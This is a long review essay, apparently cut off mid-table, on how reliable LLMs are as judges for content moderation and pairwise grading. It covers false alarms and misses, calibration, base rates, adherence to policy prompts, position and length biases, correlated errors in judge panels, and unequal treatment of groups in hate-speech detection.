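*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) combines seven public datasets into a test of about 1,400 items, roughly half of them harmful. The items include statements about social groups, online conversations, requests to chatbots, and descriptions of moral and immoral acts. Each model decided whether to flag each item and stated its confidence. In the table, false alarms are the share of harmless items that the model flagged, and misses are the share of harmful items that it did not flag.

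| Model | Accuracy | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 86% | 19% | 9% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 86% | 10% | 19% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 83% | 27% | 8% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 68% | 10% | 54% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54% | 85% | 8% |

Qwen2.5-32B and GPT-5.4 mini are equally accurate, but Qwen wrongly flags about twice as many harmless items as GPT-5.4 mini, which misses about twice as many harmful ones.

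Llama tends to flag harmless content, while OLMo tends to miss harmful content. Llama and Mistral-7B both flagged a harmless item in which someone described coming out to their parents as hard but freeing. OLMo did not flag the statement "disabled children should not be allowed in public schools", which contains no slur. Llama may have reacted to the mention of a sensitive identity, and OLMo may rely too much on offensive words, but single examples can't establish either explanation. That would require controlled tests, such as swapping one identity for another.

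Trivial details of the prompt can also change which type of error a model makes more often. The models answered "A" to flag an item and "B" to leave it alone. When Hu swapped the letters, the share of immoral acts that OLMo missed fell from 80% to 2%, but its false alarm rate rose from 3% to 73%. The swap reversed which type of error was more common in 4 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset that Hu tried, while rewording the instruction did so in only one.

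Developers also train "guard" models specifically to detect unsafe content. The four that Hu tested raised fewer false alarms than the general-purpose models did on average, but Google's ShieldGemma missed half the harmful items, and its policy covers only four types of harm. Majumdar and colleagues found a similar weakness on random Bluesky posts using the F1 score, which combines precision (P) and recall (R) as 2PR/(P + R). Meta's Llama Guard scored 0.14, compared with 0.44 for the general-purpose model it is built on, and adding Bluesky's full policy to the prompt did not close the gap.

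Most of the models in Safety-Flag are small and freely downloadable, so their error rates are weak evidence about the strongest current models.

### Expected calibration error

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far a judge's confidence is from its accuracy. Hu sorted each model's verdicts into ten bands by confidence and compared the average confidence in each band with the share of correct verdicts. ECE is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of verdicts in each band:

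ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of verdicts in band b, and N is the total. Suppose a judge gives 100 verdicts. It is 95% confident in 60 of them and gets 48 right (80%), and it is 65% confident in the other 40 and gets 24 right (60%). The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 15 and 5 percentage points, so ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05, or 0.11.

A judge can have a low ECE and still be inaccurate. On a balanced test, a judge that guessed at random and always reported 50% confidence would have an ECE of zero. OLMo had the lowest ECE of the five models in Hu's main ranking, at 0.13, even though it missed more than half the harmful items.

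Llama had the highest expected calibration error (ECE), at 0.37, but this figure averages two very different results. Its confidence must have been roughly 90% on both harmful and harmless items. It judged 92% of the harmful items correctly, so its ECE on those was only 0.03. On the harmless items its ECE was 0.73, because it judged only 15% of them correctly and wrongly flagged the rest with high confidence.

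All six general-purpose models in the main comparison were overconfident. Hu largely corrected this with temperature scaling, which divides the log-odds of each verdict by a constant chosen from labelled examples. For Llama, the constant was about 9, which turns a stated 99.9% into about 68%. Across the six models, the method cut expected calibration error (ECE) by a factor of 2.8 to 6. It changed no verdicts, because the scaling never moves a probability across 50%, so Llama still flagged 85% of the harmless items.

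### When violations are rare

Half the items in Safety-Flag are harmful, but on most platforms violations are rare. Suppose 1% of a million posts break the rules. A judge that catches 90% of the violations and wrongly flags 2% of the other posts produces 9,000 correct flags and 19,800 wrong ones, so only 31% of its flags are right. With the same two error rates, the result changes greatly with the share of violations:

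| Posts that break the rules | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 900 | 19,980 | 4% |
| 1% | 9,000 | 19,800 | 31% |
| 10% | 90,000 | 18,000 | 83% |
| 50% | 450,000 | 10,000 | 98% |

If 1% of posts are violations, the judge's false-alarm rate would have to fall from 2% to about 0.1% for 90% of its flags to be right.

A false-positive rate of 2% is realistic for current models. Majumdar and colleagues tested their four main models on a random sample of Bluesky posts, 2.7% of which were violations. The precision and recall they report imply that the models wrongly flagged between 1.5% and 3.6% of permitted posts. Only 31–55% of the models' flags were correct.

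The same models had a much higher precision, 87–88%, on posts that Bluesky had already labelled as harmful. But human annotators judged 84% of those posts to be violations, so flagging every one would have given a precision of 84%. The models flagged roughly 70% of the permitted posts in this group, presumably because these looked much more like violations than ordinary posts do. A judge's false-alarm rate on one kind of post is therefore a poor guide to its rate on another.

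Rare violations also undermine calibration. Suppose a judge is well calibrated on a test set where half the posts are harmful, so that 80% of the posts it rates at 80% are violations, or odds of 4 to 1. If only 1% of a platform's posts are violations, and they otherwise resemble the test posts, the odds fall to 4 to 99, and only about 4% of posts with that rating are violations. To get meaningful probabilities, a platform has to calibrate its judge on a representative sample of its own posts.

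### Whether models follow the rule in the prompt

A platform that edits the rule in its prompt needs the judge to follow the new wording. Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2026), in *To Jev or Not?*, tested how well models do this for hate speech. Their evaluation, HateDecide, tests ten models on four English datasets with no extra training for the task. Two of the models are OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna. Most of the others are small models set up to choose from a fixed list of answers rather than write text.

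For seven of the smaller models, the researchers compared verdicts on the same texts with and without the dataset's own definition of hate speech. For six of them, adding the definition changed 2.8% to 28% of verdicts, depending on the model and dataset. Agreement with the human labels improved significantly in 8 of the 28 comparisons, fell significantly in 8, and showed no clear change in 12. On one dataset, the definition changed Qwen3.5-4B's verdict on 21% of the texts, correcting it on 7% and introducing an error on 14%. CoPE, a model trained to apply whatever policy the prompt contains, agreed less with the human labels on three of the four datasets when given the definition.

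Breaking the definition into separate questions, such as whether the text targets a group and whether it is abusive, did not reliably help either. On three of the datasets, it significantly improved results in 6 of 30 comparisons and worsened them in 11. Neither GPT model improved significantly. The researchers did not test the GPT models without a definition, so the finding about definitions may not apply to the largest models.

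Majumdar and colleagues had more success with detailed rules. Adding Bluesky's principles and exceptions to its short label definitions roughly halved the share of posts that models flagged and raised F1 scores by up to 25%. The results probably differ because Majumdar's team labelled the posts themselves using Bluesky's categories, so the labels and the prompt followed much the same policy. In HateDecide, other teams' annotators had produced the labels, and the prompts paraphrased the datasets' documentation. The annotators' instructions for one dataset, HateXplain, are unpublished, so HateDecide used a definition from an earlier study.

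Past decisions can also convey a rule. Gemini 3.5 Flash did about as well with examples of earlier decisions (F1 of 0.59) as with Bluesky's full policy (0.60), but using the examples took about three times as long and cost about three times as much. Mazzoni and Failla (2026) found in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* that similar past cases generally helped Jev, one of the small models in HateDecide, but not a rival called Laya.

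Agreement with human labels cannot show whether a model applied the rule or flagged whatever seemed harmful. Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026), in *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, tested this by giving models the same text under three rules. The rules prohibit, respectively, prominent offensive language, harmful intent by the author, and usable instructions for causing harm. A request for advice on killing someone and getting away with it breaks the intent rule but not the instructions rule, because it contains no instructions. Llama-3.1-70B flagged it under both.

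On texts from four moderation datasets, GPT-5.2 caught 92–97% of violations under the original labels, which mix several kinds of harm. Under a rule based on intent alone, it caught 33% and 38% of violations on two of the datasets, and 73% and 90% on the other two.

A further test used texts that should get different verdicts under the rules on intent and instructions. A judge that ignores the rule and gives the same verdict twice scores zero, while random guessing would get both verdicts right 25% of the time. GPT-5.2 got both right on 17–53% of the texts, depending on the dataset, and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 7–47%.

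GPT-4.1, rather than people, scored each text in this test on six features, such as the amount of practical detail, and fixed formulas turned those scores into the labels treated as correct. To check the labels, five people judged 200 of the texts under each rule. Individually, they matched the computed labels 80% of the time on intent and 92% on instructions, so they matched both at least 72% of the time. The comparison is rough because some of the 200 texts were not the kind that should get different verdicts under the two rules, but faulty labels probably don't explain most of the models' failures. Newer models may do better.

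### What annotators' labels can stand for

A label records how particular people applied particular instructions to a text. If those people learned a platform's rules and mostly agree, their labels are a reasonable stand-in for the rules. The labels are much weaker evidence of whether a post is hateful in any general sense, because definitions of hate speech differ. In *xList-Hate*, Girón, Miralles and colleagues (2026) note that legal definitions often focus on incitement to violence or crime and give less weight to milder forms such as exclusionary rhetoric.

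Research datasets also define hate speech differently. In HateDecide, the Dynamic dataset excludes attacks on people for being men, white or heterosexual, while the MHS dataset covers hostility based on any innate characteristic. A judge that correctly applied a platform's rule against abusing men for being men would therefore be marked wrong for flagging such posts in Dynamic.

Paschalides and colleagues scored models by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for hateful and non-hateful texts. GPT-6 Sol, with the relevant definition in its prompt, scored 0.98 on HateCheck and 0.68 on MHS. HateCheck is a set of sentences written to test specific abilities, while MHS is a set of real social media comments. Real comments are probably harder to judge, but their labels may also be less consistent with the written definition.

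Distinguishing hateful posts from merely offensive ones was particularly difficult. In HateXplain, GPT-6 Sol classed 42% of the posts that annotators had called offensive as hate speech. A simple classifier based on words and letter sequences, trained on other posts from the dataset, matched the annotators' three categories slightly better than GPT-6 Sol did. It had probably learned how those annotators distinguished hateful from offensive posts, which is useful to a platform only if its moderators make the distinction in the same way.

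Benchmarks often leave out the posts that divided people most. Paschalides and colleagues dropped MHS comments without a clear majority for "yes" or "no", and Hu dropped statements about social groups with middling toxicity scores. This makes the remaining labels more reliable but probably also makes models look better than they would on all posts.

Majority voting gives a post the same label whether annotators split three to two or agree unanimously. When a post is divisive, that label mainly shows which view was more common among the annotators. In *GuardEval*, Machlovi, Saleki and colleagues (2026) treat disagreement as information about contested norms. They measure it with entropy, which is zero when all annotators agree and highest when they are evenly split. Researchers could use such a measure to report a judge's results separately for posts that people agree on and posts that divide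 them.

### Easy and hard cases

In *Content moderation by LLM*, Huang (2025) argues that accuracy should not be the main measure of LLM moderators. Platforms restrict speech without a democratic mandate, so Huang thinks moderation should aim above all for legitimacy, meaning that users have good reason to accept a platform's power over what they post.

Huang's argument depends on separating easy cases from hard ones. An easy case has a clear answer, which users want quickly and correctly. According to an earlier version of the article, *Content Moderation by LLM* (2024), a case can be hard because of complicated facts or context, a vague rule, a rule whose wording conflicts with its purpose, or several rules that point to different verdicts. Reasonable people can disagree about such cases even after careful thought. Huang notes that 26 of the 43 free-speech cases the US Supreme Court decided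 over 20 years included a dissent.

If people can't agree on the right verdict, accuracy has no clear meaning. Huang would instead judge how a platform handles hard cases by whether it gives reasons that address the facts, the rule and the user's concerns (justification), and whether it tells users about the decision and lets them comment and appeal (participation). *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) offers a related reason to keep people involved. It concludes that LLMs rely on past uses of language, while moderation depends on what words mean now in a particular community.

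One reply is that hard cases are rare, so mistakes on easy ones affect more people. Huang agrees that easy cases are the large majority and that accuracy should be the main measure for them. Bluesky's records are consistent with easy cases being the majority. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues, 2026) examined 10.7 million labels that the platform's moderation service applied to posts in 2025. About 7.3 million were for pornography, with a median delay of seven seconds, which suggests automation. The median delay for "rude" was 8.4 days, which suggests that people were more involved.

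Whether easy cases produce most of the errors depends on how rare hard cases are and how good the judge is. Suppose a judge gets 2% of easy cases wrong and half its verdicts on hard cases count as wrong. If 1% of a million cases are hard, it makes 19,800 errors on easy cases and 5,000 on hard ones. Alipour and colleagues traced about 7% of Reddit moderation actions to disputes purely between people. If 7% of the million cases are hard, the judge makes 18,600 errors on easy cases and 35,000 on hard ones. The two error counts are equal when just under 4% of cases are hard.

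Better models make fewer easy mistakes, so hard cases make up a larger share of their errors. None of the models that Majumdar and colleagues tested flagged any of 1,000 posts from verified organisations such as news outlets and universities. Llama-3.1-8B, by contrast, flagged 94% of the harmless statements about social groups in Safety-Flag. The reply to Huang therefore applies most strongly to weak, cheap models, which a platform might well choose for bulk decisions.

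Some of Huang's case against using LLMs on easy posts is also out of date. The 2024 version calls them slow and expensive, at a few seconds per post. In HateDecide, GPT-5.6 Luna took a median of 0.8 seconds per text and cost $0.12 per thousand texts. Long policies and images still raise the cost, though. Running Gemini 3.5 Flash on 4,000 Bluesky posts cost up to $49, or about $12,000 per million posts.

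Justification is an imperfect measure because a model can find support for either verdict. When Majumdar and colleagues asked two models to quote the parts of Bluesky's policy behind their decisions, Google's Gemma 4 tended to cite the definition of "rude" for posts it flagged, while Qwen3.5 did not flag the same posts and tended to cite the exceptions. Either explanation could satisfy a user who saw only that one. Reasons are more useful when the user can challenge them, so justification depends heavily on participation.

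Huang is right that a single accuracy figure means little for posts on which informed people disagree. But accuracy should remain the main measure for most verdicts, as Huang's own framework implies. Someone whose harmless post about coming out is removed needs it restored more than they need a well-written explanation. An appeal could also restore the post, so participation matters in easy cases as well as hard ones.

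*Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) describes a similar division of labour, in which LLMs handle easy cases automatically and give human experts reasons on hard ones. Dividing cases this way requires a way to tell which are hard. Huang suggests treating a case as hard when the LLM has low confidence or disagrees with a human moderator. Low confidence is a poor signal if the judge is overconfident. Llama's confidence was about as high on harmless items as on harmful ones, so many of its false alarms would be treated as easy cases and never reach a person.

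## Experiments on position and length preference

Comparing a judge's verdicts with human labels shows how often the two disagree, but seldom why. To test whether an irrelevant feature affects a judge's verdict, researchers change only that feature and check whether the verdict changes. Most of these experiments concern the order and length of chatbots' answers. Order affects the strongest recent judges much less than it affected those of 2023 and 2024, but the results for length conflict.

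### Swapping and padding

In a swap test, a judge compares the same two answers twice, in opposite orders. A judge that changes its choice must be wrong at least once, unless the answers are equally good. The test needs no human labels, and it can expose a bias that accuracy scores miss. Lukassen and colleagues note that the public dataset they used always put the better answer first, so a judge that favoured the first answer would have looked accurate. They shuffled the order before testing.

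Two common summaries of a swap test are the flip rate, which is the share of pairs on which the judge's choice changes with the order, and the net position bias, which is how far its share of first-place choices is from 50%. A judge with almost no net bias can still give many verdicts that depend on order. Suppose a judge sees 100 pairs of answers in both orders. On 12 pairs it picks whichever answer comes first both times, and on 8 it picks whichever comes second both times, so its flip rate is 20%. But it chose the first answer in 104 of its 200 verdicts, or 52%, so its net position bias is only 2 percentage points.

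In a padding test, researchers lengthen an answer without improving it. This isolates the effect of length, which a correlation cannot do. But it is hard to add words without changing anything else. When a model lengthened résumés for *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), it also added professional certifications, so a preference for the longer résumés could have been reasonable. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) describes a sensible check, in which three people compared each of 250 padded answers with the original.

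The result also depends on which answer the researchers pad. If a judge marks down padded answers, padding the worse answer only makes the judge look more accurate. The harm appears when the better answer is padded, because the judge may then pick the worse one.

### How often order changes the verdict

Lukassen and colleagues ran the swap test on 439 pairs of chatbot answers. They subtracted the verdict changes that occur when a comparison is repeated without swapping. Beyond those, swapping changed 37 of every 100 verdicts by GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21 of every 100 by GPT-4o. For five LLMs released in 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, it changed between 1 and 6 of every 100.

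In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) found higher flip rates on LLMBar, a set of 419 answer pairs in which the worse answer is often superficially appealing. Qwen3-1.7B, the smallest of their eight main judges, changed 32% of its verdicts when the order of the answers was reversed. Four versions of MiniMax's M2 model changed 12–15%. More accurate judges changed fewer verdicts, and the correlation between accuracy and flip rate was −0.96.

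Much of the gap between the two studies comes from the metric. Yang and colleagues counted every changed verdict, including those that would have changed if the same comparison had simply been repeated. By that measure, the 2026 judges in the study by Lukassen and colleagues changed 4–15% of their verdicts, close to the MiniMax figures. Separating bias from chance matters for diagnosis, but a student or user affected by an unstable verdict is no better off if the cause was chance. A judge that flips on 14% of pairs with a clear winner, and is shown each pair once in random order, will get about 7% of them wrong through flipping alone.

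The effect of order also depends heavily on the material being judged. Norman and colleagues found a median flip rate of 9% on MT-Bench, the chatbot comparisons from the 2023 study, and 17% on JudgeBench, which has harder questions with objectively correct answers in subjects such as mathematics and coding. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a net position bias of only 4 percentage points on MT-Bench. But on news summaries in *BayesJudge* (2026), order affected its verdict on 908 pairs. It chose whichever summary came second both times on 794 of those pairs, and whichever came first both times on one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had almost no preference for either position on the same summaries.

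The highest flip rates also come from news summaries. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four judges compare summaries of 200 science articles from the *Guardian*. When the judges had to pick a winner, they flipped on 24–53% of pairs, depending on the judge and the prompt layout. The summaries were almost equal in length and similar in content, so often neither was clearly better.

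The layout also changed which position a judge preferred. When the article came before the two summaries, DeepSeek-V3.1 picked whichever summary came first both times on 52% of pairs, and whichever came second both times on 1%. When the article came last, the judge favoured the second position, on 26% of pairs against 7% for the first. In seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge leaned towards the summary next to the article. A platform or school that measured a judge's position bias would therefore have to measure it again after rearranging the prompt.

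There is some support for the idea that flips happen only on pairs where the choice hardly matters. Jev returns a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text. In an earlier test that Lukassen and colleagues cite, it changed 46% of the verdicts it had given with less than 60% confidence, but only 3 of the 1,293 it had given with at least 90%.

Other evidence suggests that verdicts that flip with the order can be real mistakes. In *Tampered ML* (2026), judges compared a research design with a copy containing a planted flaw, and they often picked the sound design in only one of the two orders. In the order where Claude Opus 4.6 was right, its explanation identified the flaw 92% of the time, so the model could find the flaw even though its choice depended on the order.

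Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, reports that position bias is now negligible, with a net preference of at most 0.04 across five models. That test used two identical answers and allowed ties. A judge can easily call identical answers a tie, so the result is weak evidence of how judges treat answers that differ.

### Whether padding helps

The three studies that disagree most about length measured different things. Norman and colleagues correlated the difference in length between two unpadded MT-Bench answers with the verdict and found correlations below 0.011 for all 21 judges. Soumik had Gemini 2.5 Flash expand 50 answers to about 2.8 times their length without adding facts, and counted how often each judge chose the longer version. Lukassen and colleagues took 500 pairs of answers to mathematics and science questions and padded each answer in turn with filler written by GPT-4-Turbo.

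| Study | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Norman and colleagues | Correlation of length difference with verdict | Below 0.011 for all 21 judges |
| Zarei and colleagues | Share of decided comparisons won by the longer summary | 74%, or 57% after equalising lengths |
| Soumik | Share choosing the expanded answer minus share choosing the original | −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4, −0.04 for GPT-4o, +0.24 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, +0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and +0.44 for Llama 3.3 70B |
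| Yang and colleagues | Effect of adding the same filler text to answers | 0.55 for the weakest judge, about 0.13 for MiniMax |
| Lukassen and colleagues | Accuracy after padding the better answer | Median for 2026 LLMs fell from 97% to 85% |

A judge can react strongly to padding and still show a correlation near zero. If it rewards answers that are longer because they contain more, and penalizes answers that are longer because they ramble, the two effects can cancel out. Norman and colleagues also used a single prompt and switched off the models' built-in reasoning, and they caution against concluding that length bias has disappeared.

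The 74% figure for summaries is no clearer as evidence of bias. The winning and losing summaries differed by only 13 or 14 words on average, but that is enough for one more fact, so equalising the lengths removed words and probably some content too. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026), judges ranked five chatbot answers at a time, and the longer answer ranked higher in just 53.7% of the roughly 149,000 pairs implied by those rankings.

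Soumik's results come closer to isolating the effect of length, but the expansions added "detail and elaboration", which some readers would find useful, and no human checked whether the longer versions were better. Claude's apparent preference for brevity is a difference of six pairs out of 50. The differences for Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro, 22 and 20 pairs, are much harder to attribute to chance. Even these judges did not choose on length alone. In a second test, all five models preferred a complete answer to one cut to about 40% of its length in 88–100% of 25 pairs.

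The newer models that Lukassen and colleagues tested all penalized padding. Padding the better answer changed between 10 and 19 of every 100 verdicts beyond chance, while padding the worse answer barely helped it. GPT-3.5 Turbo instead favored padded answers. Its accuracy rose from 86% to 95% when the better answer was padded and fell to 72% when the worse one was.

This suggests that the earlier preference for length has reversed in the strongest models, and that the difference Soumik found between model families may not last. Gemini 2.5 favoured expanded answers, while Gemini 3.8 Flash marked padded ones down. But the two studies used different filler as well as different models, so we can't tell from them whether the change of model caused the reversal.

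Punishing padding is also not clearly a mistake. In the pairs that Lukassen and colleagues used, both answers were correct and the worse one was only less clear. Padding the better answer may have made it the less clear of the two, in which case a changed verdict would be right. People would have to judge the padded pairs again to settle this.

### Judging in both orders

The usual remedy for position bias is to run the judge twice on each pair, with the responses in opposite orders, and record a tie if the verdicts differ. Soumik measured the effect on five judges. On 400 MT-Bench pairs, agreement with human verdicts rose by between 0.7 and 4.7 percentage points, and only the largest gain, for Gemini 2.5 Flash, was statistically significant. On 200 pairs from LLMBar, accuracy fell for every judge, by 1.5 to 11.1 points.

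Accuracy falls largely because LLMBar counts every tie as wrong, since each of its pairs has a better answer. On MT-Bench, people sometimes called a tie, so a judge's tie could be correct. Suppose a judge is right in both orders on 70 of 100 LLMBar pairs, wrong in both on 10, and changes its choice on 20. If it sees each pair once, in random order, it will get about 80 right and 20 wrong. If it sees both orders and declares a tie when they conflict, it will get 70 right, but it will pick the worse answer only 10 times. The remedy is therefore more useful where a person can decide the ties than where every pair needs an automatic verdict.

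A judge that returns probabilities can avoid ties by averaging them across the two orders. Lukassen and colleagues tried this with eight models of the same type as Jev. Swapping the order had changed 8 to 24 of every 100 verdicts from these models. Averaging removes the position bias because each answer appears once in each place, but accuracy changed by only −0.2 to +3.8 points, and only one model's gain was clearly more than chance. Removing the bias does not help the judge tell which answer is better, and it doubles the cost.

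### Reasoning, ties and instructions

In Soumik's tests, asking judges to reason step by step before giving a verdict helped Claude Sonnet 4 much more than the other four models. Its agreement with people on MT-Bench rose from 58% to 65%, and its accuracy on LLMBar rose from 74% to 87%. The other judges gained at most 2 points on MT-Bench and 4 on LLMBar. Having judges first score each answer on five criteria changed their MT-Bench results by between −1 and +2 points.

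Combining reasoning, criteria and both orders produced the best MT-Bench results for Claude (+11.5 points), Gemini 2.5 Flash (+7.5) and Llama (+4.5). On LLMBar, the same combination lowered Llama's accuracy from 67% to 54%. None of the methods consistently reduced the preference for longer answers across the models.

Zarei and colleagues tested two changes. They let the judge answer "equal", and they had it write an analysis of the summaries before comparing them on four criteria. With both changes, the share of comparisons in which the answer depended on the order of the summaries fell by 44–65%. Either change alone could increase that share. In one layout, offering "equal" to GPT-5 mini raised it from 50% to 53%, because the judge often answered "equal" in one order and picked a winner in the other.

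These reductions overstate the gain over an ordinary prompt. They are measured against judging the four criteria separately, which usually made judges less consistent than asking for an overall winner. Compared with simply asking for a winner, the combined method did better in seven of eight settings and worse in the other. Judges using it named the same winner in both orders in only 9–29% of comparisons and said "equal" both times in 51–67%. The researchers had no human verdicts, so the method may have identified real ties or merely made the judges noncommittal.

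Telling a judge to ignore order and length is not enough to remove their influence. Every prompt that Lukassen and colleagues used contained both instructions, yet padding still lowered accuracy and the Jev-like models still reacted to order. The instructions may have helped somewhat, since the study did not test prompts without them. An instruction to ignore length might also be hard to follow properly, because long-windedness is a legitimate reason to prefer another answer.

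Another approach is to correct for length afterwards. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) describes a 2024 method that estimates how much length contributes to a judge's preferences and removes that contribution from a chatbot's overall win rate. This can make a ranking of chatbots fairer, but it doesn't change the individual verdicts, which are what matter to a student or a user whose post has been removed.

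### Why panels disappoint

If one judge is unreliable, an obvious solution is to ask several and take the majority verdict. Suppose five judges are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently. The majority is right when at least three of them are:

10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ = 0.20 + 0.41 + 0.33 = 0.94

If five judges err independently, three of them are unlikely to be wrong about the same item. But LLM judges tend to make mistakes on the same items. Suppose 10 items in every 100 fool all five judges, and the judges err independently on the other 90. A judge with 80% accuracy overall must get 80 of those 90 right, on average. A majority vote gets 89 of the 90 right and all 10 of the difficult items wrong, so its accuracy is 89%.

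Yang and colleagues use a more general model, in which the chance that a judge is right varies from item to item. If p is a judge's average accuracy and ρ is the correlation between judges' errors, that chance follows a beta distribution with parameters

α = p(1/ρ − 1) and β = (1 − p)(1/ρ − 1)

When ρ is high, most items are either easy for every judge or hard for every judge. For five judges with an average accuracy of 80%, the model gives these results:

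| Correlation between errors | Accuracy of the majority |
|---|---|
| 0 | 94% |
| 0.39 | 83% |
| 0.70 | 81% |
| 1 | 80% |

A correlation of 0.39 is realistic for a panel of different models. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that average for nine LLMs that labelled 1,000 items. All nine were wrong on 51 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one. The number of independent votes that a panel of k judges is worth is

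k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

With k = 9 and ρ = 0.39, that is about 2.2.

Asking one model several times is even less useful. On LLMBar, Yang and colleagues found error correlations of 0.66–0.71 between repeated verdicts by the MiniMax models and 0.94–0.97 for the Qwen3 models. Panels of five votes by Qwen3-1.7B were right 48% of the time, compared with 46% for a single vote. The statistical model that allowed for correlated errors predicted the accuracy of such panels to within 2 percentage points, whereas assuming independence typically gave predictions that were off by 8 or 9.

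The OpRaise team's combined essay marks fit the same pattern, as they were no more accurate than the best single model's. Yang and colleagues found that mixing model families did not make the errors independent. A panel also cannot remove a shared position bias, because if most of the judges favour the answer next to the source text, the majority vote will too.

### From chatbot answers to essays and posts

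Schools that rank essays by comparing them in pairs can use a swap test, because the task has the same structure as these experiments. They should vary which essay comes first. Comparing every pair of 30 essays in both orders takes 870 verdicts instead of 435. The ranking may be more dependable than the individual verdicts, because order effects can partly cancel out across many comparisons. Zarei and colleagues found that their four judges ranked the summarising models in broadly similar ways but agreed only modestly on individual pairs, with kappas of 0.29–0.52.

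The rates are unlikely to carry over to student essays. Results already differ widely between chatbot answers, news summaries and research designs, and student essays are longer than most of these and less polished. Many rubrics reward concision, so a judge that marks down a padded essay may be applying the rubric correctly. A useful test would have examiners mark the original and padded essays too, and compare the change in their marks with the change in the judge's.

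The order and names of the rubric levels, labels or worked examples in a prompt can change a judge's verdict, even when it marks a single essay or moderates a single post rather than comparing two answers. Hu's experiment with the letters "A" and "B" is an example from moderation. Lukassen and colleagues cite another study in which swapping the names of the options flipped about a third of Jev's yes-or-no answers. A school or platform can test its prompt by reordering the levels, labels or examples without changing their meaning, counting the verdicts that change, and subtracting the number that change when the same prompt is repeated.

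Scores for single answers can also change when someone adds redundant material. In *MM-JudgeBias*, Lee, Park and Im (2026) had models score answers to questions about images on a scale from 1 to 10, then added a written description of the image to the question, leaving the image and the answer unchanged. GPT-5.1's scores moved on average by about 9% of the largest possible change, or roughly 0.6 of a point for an answer that first scored 8. Some of that movement would have occurred if the model had scored the same material twice, and the measure does not subtract it. An equivalent test for moderation would be to add harmless sentences to a post that breaks a rule and see whether the judge still flags it.

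## Experiments on unequal treatment of groups

Swap tests can also show whether a judge treats groups of people differently. In moderation, researchers change only the group a sentence names and compare the verdicts. In marking, they change the name or background attached to an essay, or rewrite the essay in another style. The moderation experiments have found clear differences between groups. The evidence on marking is weaker, partly because most of it can't separate bias from real differences in the quality of the work.

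### Hateful statements about women

Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, used 421 sentence templates from HateCheck, of which 325 are hateful and 96 are not. Each template has seven versions, one each about women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. Four models from Chinese developers judged every version in September 2026.

For each hateful template, the researchers scored a model 1 if it missed the version about women and 0 if it judged that version correctly, then subtracted the share of the other six versions that it missed. The excess miss rate for women is the average of these differences over all hateful templates. Balanced accuracy, in the table, is the average of a model's accuracy on hateful items and its accuracy on non-hateful items.

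| Model | Balanced accuracy | Excess miss rate for women (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval | Hateful templates with different verdicts for different groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hy4 Preview | 95.9% | 8.3 | 5.4 to 11.2 | 10.5% |
| DeepSeek Flash | 96.6% | 4.4 | 2.3 to 6.6 | 6.2% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 96.5% | 1.6 | 0.4 to 3.1 | 2.2% |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 95.3% | 0.6 | −0.1 to 1.5 | 0.9% |

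Hy4 missed 32 of the hateful statements about women, or about 10%, compared with an implied average of roughly 1.5% for the other groups. It also missed statements about immigrants 2.9 percentage points more often than the same statements about others.

Overall accuracy does not reveal this gap, so a platform could choose Hy4 for its 96% accuracy without noticing that it protects women less. The least accurate model, MiniMax, had the smallest gap. Because a seventh of the statements are about women, Hy4's excess miss rate of 8.3 points on those statements adds 1.2 points to its overall miss rate. Balanced accuracy gives hateful items half the weight, which reduces the effect to 0.6 points.

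The models also gave short reasons for their verdicts. Hy4 let through "I really can't stand women like you", calling it "personal dislike toward a specific individual based on gender". When the same sentence was about trans people, Hy4 flagged it as aversion to them "as a group". Hy4 missed the version about women but caught versions about other groups on 30 templates. On 22 of them, its reason for the miss said the statement was personal or did not attack a group, while its reason for at least one other version cited a protected group. DeepSeek did the same on 9 of its 16 such templates. A stated reason may not be what produced the verdict, but a user or moderator who read these reasons side by side would see two standards.

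The wording of the templates may partly explain the models' unequal treatment of groups. "That woman" is an ordinary way to refer to one person, whereas "that trans person" draws attention to the group, so the same template can mean slightly different things. "I have so much disdain for these women" could be about a few particular women. But this can't explain why Hy4 also missed "Women are just so sickening", which is about women in general.

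Wang and Song then added HateCheck's definition of hate speech, which lists sex as a protected characteristic, to the prompt. The excess miss rate for women fell from 8.3 to 6.7 points for Hy4 and from 4.4 to 2.6 points for DeepSeek. Neither fall was statistically significant, though the data are also compatible with a fall of about 4 points. The definition does not mention immigration status, and Hy4's excess miss rate for immigrants rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points. Some of Hy4's written reasons mentioned that immigrants were not on the list. This is arguably a correct reading of the definition, so a platform that lists protected groups in its prompt needs to check the list for omissions.

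### How far systems disagree about the same sentences

Platforms can also treat groups differently because they use different judges. Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, built more than 1.3 million sentences by combining 125 groups with fixed hateful, neutral and positive phrases. They ran them through seven systems: four general-purpose LLMs, moderation services from OpenAI and Mistral, and Google's Perspective API. Each system returned a score from 0 to 1, with higher scores for more hateful content. These are some of the average scores for the same hateful sentences about two groups:

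| System | "Woke people" | Christians |
|---|---|---|
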